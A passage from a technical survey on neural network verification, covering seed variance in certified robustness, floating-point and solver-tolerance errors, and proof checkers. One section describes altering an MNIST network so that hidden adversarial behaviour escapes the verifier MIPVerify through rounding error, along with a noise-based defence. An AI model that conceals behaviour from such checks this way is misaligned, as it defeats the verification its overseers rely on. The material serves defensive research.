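Verification results apply to one set of trained weights, so a claim that a training method produces robust networks also has to account for variation between training runs.

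Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small residual network on MNIST, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per query. They did the same with images of the surface of Mars, which the network had to classify by whether they showed frost.

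| Data | l∞ radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The copies' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars data. Part of this contrast arises because Le and Cao stopped training each copy once it reached a set accuracy.

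The choice of radii also makes the variation look large. On MNIST, the mean certified share falls by about 30 percentage points for every 0.001 added to the radius, so a difference of about 0.001 between the copies' certified radii would produce roughly the standard deviation of 28.9 points. This would be visible in a plot of certified share against radius, but not in results for a single radius on the steep part of the curve.

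Le and Cao count an image only if the verifier proves it robust within the time limit, so timeouts and adversarial examples both lower a copy's score. Their radii are far below the typical distances that Bosman and colleagues found for other normally trained MNIST networks, so many of the uncertified images may have been timeouts. The copies may therefore differ more in how easy they are to verify than in how robust they are.

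To check whether a copy's good score was just luck, Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and compared the copies' scores on each. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so the differences between copies were real and not caused by the choice of images. On the Mars data it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. At five of the six radii tested on that data, the standard deviation of the copies' scores was 4.9 to 6.3 points, not much more than the 4 to 5 points that chance alone can produce with 100 images.

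Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported gains in certified robustness without confidence intervals. The largest gain in each was between 2 and 10 points, less than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. They conclude that such gains are unconvincing. This goes further than their evidence allows, because they trained their own copies in the ordinary way, while the surveyed papers propose methods for improving certified robustness, whose results may vary less between runs. Settling the question for those methods would require repeated training runs.

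Choosing the best of ten copies doesn't solve the problem. The chosen network's certificates are valid, but its score on the images used to choose it is likely to overstate its score on new ones. Le and Cao compare choosing a network this way to tuning a setting on the test set. A new set of images would give a fair estimate.

### What to report

A paper with partial results should state:

- how the researchers chose the inputs, and whether they excluded misclassified ones;
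- how many inputs the network misclassified, how many had an adversarial example, how many received a certificate, and how many stayed undecided;
- the norm, the radii, the verifier, the hardware and the limits on time and memory, with timeouts and memory failures counted separately;
- for distances, both ends of every bracket, with a lower end of zero where the verifier certified nothing;
- the attack distances of solved and unsolved inputs, side by side;
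- for comparisons between networks, the results on the inputs solved for both, along with attack distances on all inputs;
- a confidence interval for sampling error, separate from the range due to undecided inputs;
- for claims about a training method, the number of training runs and the spread between them.

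## Whether an exact answer holds for the network that runs

The definition of exact distance treats a network as a formula over the real numbers, but the network that classifies images is a program that stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. A correct answer about the formula can therefore be wrong about the program. Verifiers also round, so their answers can be wrong even about the formula.

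### Rounding and the order of additions

Networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while MILP solvers such as Gurobi work in double precision, which keeps about sixteen. Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors can add up because a logit can depend on millions of operations.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, the result rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

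Software orders the additions in a sum for speed. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel, while a CPU may group the same terms differently. A library may also use different algorithms for different batch sizes (the number of images processed at once), so an image can get slightly different logits alone than in a batch. These differences change the predicted class only where the two largest logits are nearly equal, as they are at the nearest adversarial example.

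In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five implementations of convolution, the main operation in many image networks. They changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, and the logits changed irregularly. No ReLU switched state, so in exact arithmetic the logits would have changed linearly.

### How a tolerance changes the answer

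Solver tolerances are much larger than rounding errors in double precision. By default, Gurobi accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a binary variable within 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1 as an integer.

This matters most when the encoding contains large constants. Take the small network, with M = 10,000 in place of both −l and u. The upper limits on a ReLU's output y are then y ≤ M·a and y ≤ z + M(1 − a). At a = 0.00001 the solver counts the ReLU as off, but its output can be 0.1. At a = 0.99999 the solver counts it as on, but its output can be 0.1 too high. At the input (0.65, 1.15), this gives:

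| | True value | Value the solver can accept |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rival's score | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The solver can therefore report an l∞ distance of 1.15, 8% below the exact distance of 1.25, and return an "adversarial example" that the network classifies correctly. With the tighter limits l = −3.5 and u = 2.5, the same tolerance lowers the reported distance by only about 0.00003.

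A tolerance can also hide an adversarial example. At radius 1.2504, the rival's score reaches 2.0008, but it exceeds 2 only in triangles with legs of 0.0008 at two corners of the allowed square. A verifier that ignores leads smaller than 0.001 would wrongly certify this radius. Rounding can have the same effect earlier in the computation. If a ReLU's upper bound comes out as 0 when the true value is slightly positive, the verifier treats the ReLU as off even for inputs that turn it on.

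### Wrong answers from complete verifiers

Jia and Rinard trained an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network for robustness. For each network, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had certified, at an l∞ radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched within the certified radius for inputs that the running network classified differently. The table gives the number of images, out of 32, for which they found such an input.

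| Implementation of convolution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN implicit multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of those successes, 32 were with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate. Some searches failed because the solver timed out, so other certificates may have been wrong too.

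These error rates are for darkened images that were all on the verge of failing, so they don't apply to ordinary test images. But computing an exact distance puts every image in a similar position, because it raises the certified radius until the proof only just holds. Stopping the bisection at a tolerance of 0.001 usually leaves some room for rounding error. In the small network, a radius 0.001 below the exact distance leaves the true class ahead by 0.002, thousands of times the rounding error of a single-precision number of that size.

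The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds in effect gave it a safety margin. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports that rounding also led to adversarial examples within the certified radii of unaltered test images.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that the errors can be far larger if someone designs a network to exploit them. They altered the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs so that adjusting one pixel by at most 0.05 changed the prediction for every image. The correct adversarial error at radius 0.1 was then 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%, the value for the original network, because a rounding error in the solver hid the added behaviour.

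Zombori and colleagues also tested MIPVerify on thousands of versions of a very small network, each of which had an adversarial example. MIPVerify reported every time that none existed, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK. Different solvers can make the same rounding error, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This did not change the original network's test accuracy or MIPVerify's answer for any test image. On an altered network whose hidden behaviour survived the noise, MIPVerify now exposed that behaviour for 98.3% of the images. The noise switches the hidden behaviour off about half the time, so they suggest that a certifier could approve the noisy copy of a network instead of the network itself. The defence works against this attack, but they expect that other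 attacks are possible.

### Queries with known answers

A wrong certificate is hard to notice because the right answer to a difficult query is usually unknown. The 2026 competition therefore included two benchmarks, described by Ladner and colleagues, that test correctness. SAT ReLU turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logic formulas into networks, so the answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench includes queries with adversarial examples that PGD is unlikely to find.

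*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* introduces VeriStress-GT, a program that generates queries with known answers, and tests five verifiers on 225 robust queries. For 31 of these, a MILP was solved to find the exact l∞ distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example in a small ReLU network, and the query used a radius between 0.5 and 0.9999 times that distance.

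Most of the other queries come with a short proof of robustness that may be hard for a verifier to reproduce. In one group, for example, the network contains pairs of ReLUs whose inputs always have a positive sum. At least one ReLU in each pair is therefore on, but a relaxation that treats the two separately allows both to be off.

Each verifier had 600 seconds per query on a server with 32 processor cores.

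| Verifier | Certified (correct) | Reported an adversarial example (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The paper attributes many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers gave wrong answers at 0.999 times the exact distance. On the 31 queries based on exact distances, NeuralSAT certified 27 and α,β-CROWN certified 19.

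Some of the known answers are less certain than others. If the exact distance is 0.05, a radius of 0.9999 times that distance is only 0.000005 smaller. This gap is five times a typical solver tolerance, so the MILP that supplied the answer could be slightly off. For 22 polynomial networks, the answer relies on a numerical search that found no violation from 50 random starts, which does not prove that none exists.

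Separate tests at radii above the exact distance, where an adversarial example must exist, revealed a more serious error. When a query allowed several kinds of violation, such as different rival classes, one popular verifier checked them in turn with a MILP but returned only the last answer. It could find an adversarial example for one class and still certify the input because the last class had none. The bug was unrelated to rounding, and the developers have fixed it.

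### Replaying adversarial examples

An upper bound on the exact distance depends on a single input. Checking it takes very little compute: run the network on that input and measure its distance from the original. For the false example at (0.65, 1.15), the small network gives the rival class a score of 1.8, so the true class still scores higher.

The check should use the deployed program on its usual hardware and at its usual batch size, since another implementation may classify the input differently. If the check fails, the point no longer establishes an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, but other adversarial examples may still exist within the same radius. An attack that starts from the failed point may also find a real adversarial example slightly farther away.

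The competition tightened its check in 2026. Earlier editions accepted adversarial examples that slightly violated the query's constraints. Ladner and colleagues point out that this could make two contradictory answers both correct, because an example might exist only under the loosened constraints. Now the input must satisfy the constraints exactly, and one fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime computes the network's output. If the output misses the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the verifier that submitted the example still gets full points, but the example doesn't count against verifiers that certified the query. A different program could still give a different result in a very close case.

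Replaying an adversarial example on the network can confirm the upper bounds that Carlini and colleagues report, but not the lower bounds that Bosman and colleagues report, because a lower bound is a claim about every input within the radius.

### Outward rounding and exact arithmetic

Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a small safety margin, such as certifying a radius of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because on some networks an unsound verifier's error may be much larger than the margin.

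With outward rounding, a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its intervals always contain the true values. Some incomplete verifiers already do this. A complete verifier would need to do it both when computing l and u beforehand and in the solver. The looser intervals may leave some close queries undecided.

Correct bounds on the formula may still exclude what the program computes. In the example with three significant digits, the true sum is 100.8. A verifier that uses more digits could correctly bound it between 100.79 and 100.81, but the program outputs 100 or 101. The bounds must therefore allow for the program's own rounding in every order of addition it might use. Jia and Rinard note that switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision chip can invalidate such a guarantee, and they recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

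Exact arithmetic stores numbers as fractions and never rounds. Exact MILP solvers exist, but Jia and Rinard expect them to be too slow for the amount of computation in a neural network. The neuron bounds would also have to be exact, and the result would hold only for a network that itself ran in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard found no deep-learning library that supports exact arithmetic.

Another option is to change the network so that rounding no longer matters. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, and the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, the program can round each result back to the correct multiple. The verifier and the program then compute the same values. However, this restricts the network, and researchers know less about training and verifying networks of this kind.

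General software verifiers can analyse the program's code directly, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375, but in that configuration it also gave 69 wrong ones. ESBMC had the best result without wrong answers, solving 162 tasks correctly and running out of time or memory on the other 750.

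### Proofs for a separate checker

A verifier can also output a proof of its lower bound for a much simpler program to check, so users need to trust only the checker. For each case in the search, the proof combines linear inequalities into a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such a combination exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

In the small network at radius 1.2, where x1 is at most 0.7 and x2 lies between −1.2 and 1.2, the search ended with three cases. The proof gives a reason why none of them reaches the required score of 2:

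| Case | Reason | Largest possible h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 off | h1 = 0, and x1 − x2 ≤ 1.9, so h2 ≤ 1.9 | 1.9 |
| h1 on, h2 off | h1 = x1 + x2 ≤ 0.7 + 1.2 | 1.9 |
| both on | h1 + h2 = 2·x1 ≤ 1.4 | 1.4 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and repeats the arithmetic, using fractions if it must be exact. The step from x1 − x2 ≤ 1.9 to h2 ≤ 1.9 uses the ReLU, so it needs its own rule, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls a bound tightening lemma.

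According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one contradiction using exact fractions grows only in proportion to the size of the data. But a proof has to cover every case in the search, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

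Marabou can produce such proofs. In the tests in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), 97 of 113 certified queries had proofs in which every case passed the check. The other 16 proofs contained errors, although the certificates were correct. The proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, and only some of the verifier's features work when it is producing proofs, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

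Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so it can make rounding errors too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement whose core has been proved correct. The new checker accepted Marabou's proofs for all 90 queries about a robot-navigation network.

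*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a logic solver and writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent checker can read. It reports valid proofs in the vast majority of cases and much better performance than existing tools that produce comparable proofs. But few verifiers produce proofs, because most developers put speed first.

Even a perfectly checked proof applies only to the network it describes. If that description is the real-number formula, checking the proof rules out errors by the verifier but not differences between the formula and the program. *TorchLean* (2026) narrows this gap by using one definition of the network, written in the proof assistant Lean, for both running and verifying it. Other solvers can supply the certificates, which Lean checks against that definition. The theorem would still not cover a GPU library that rounds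 differently unless the definition also described that library's rounding.
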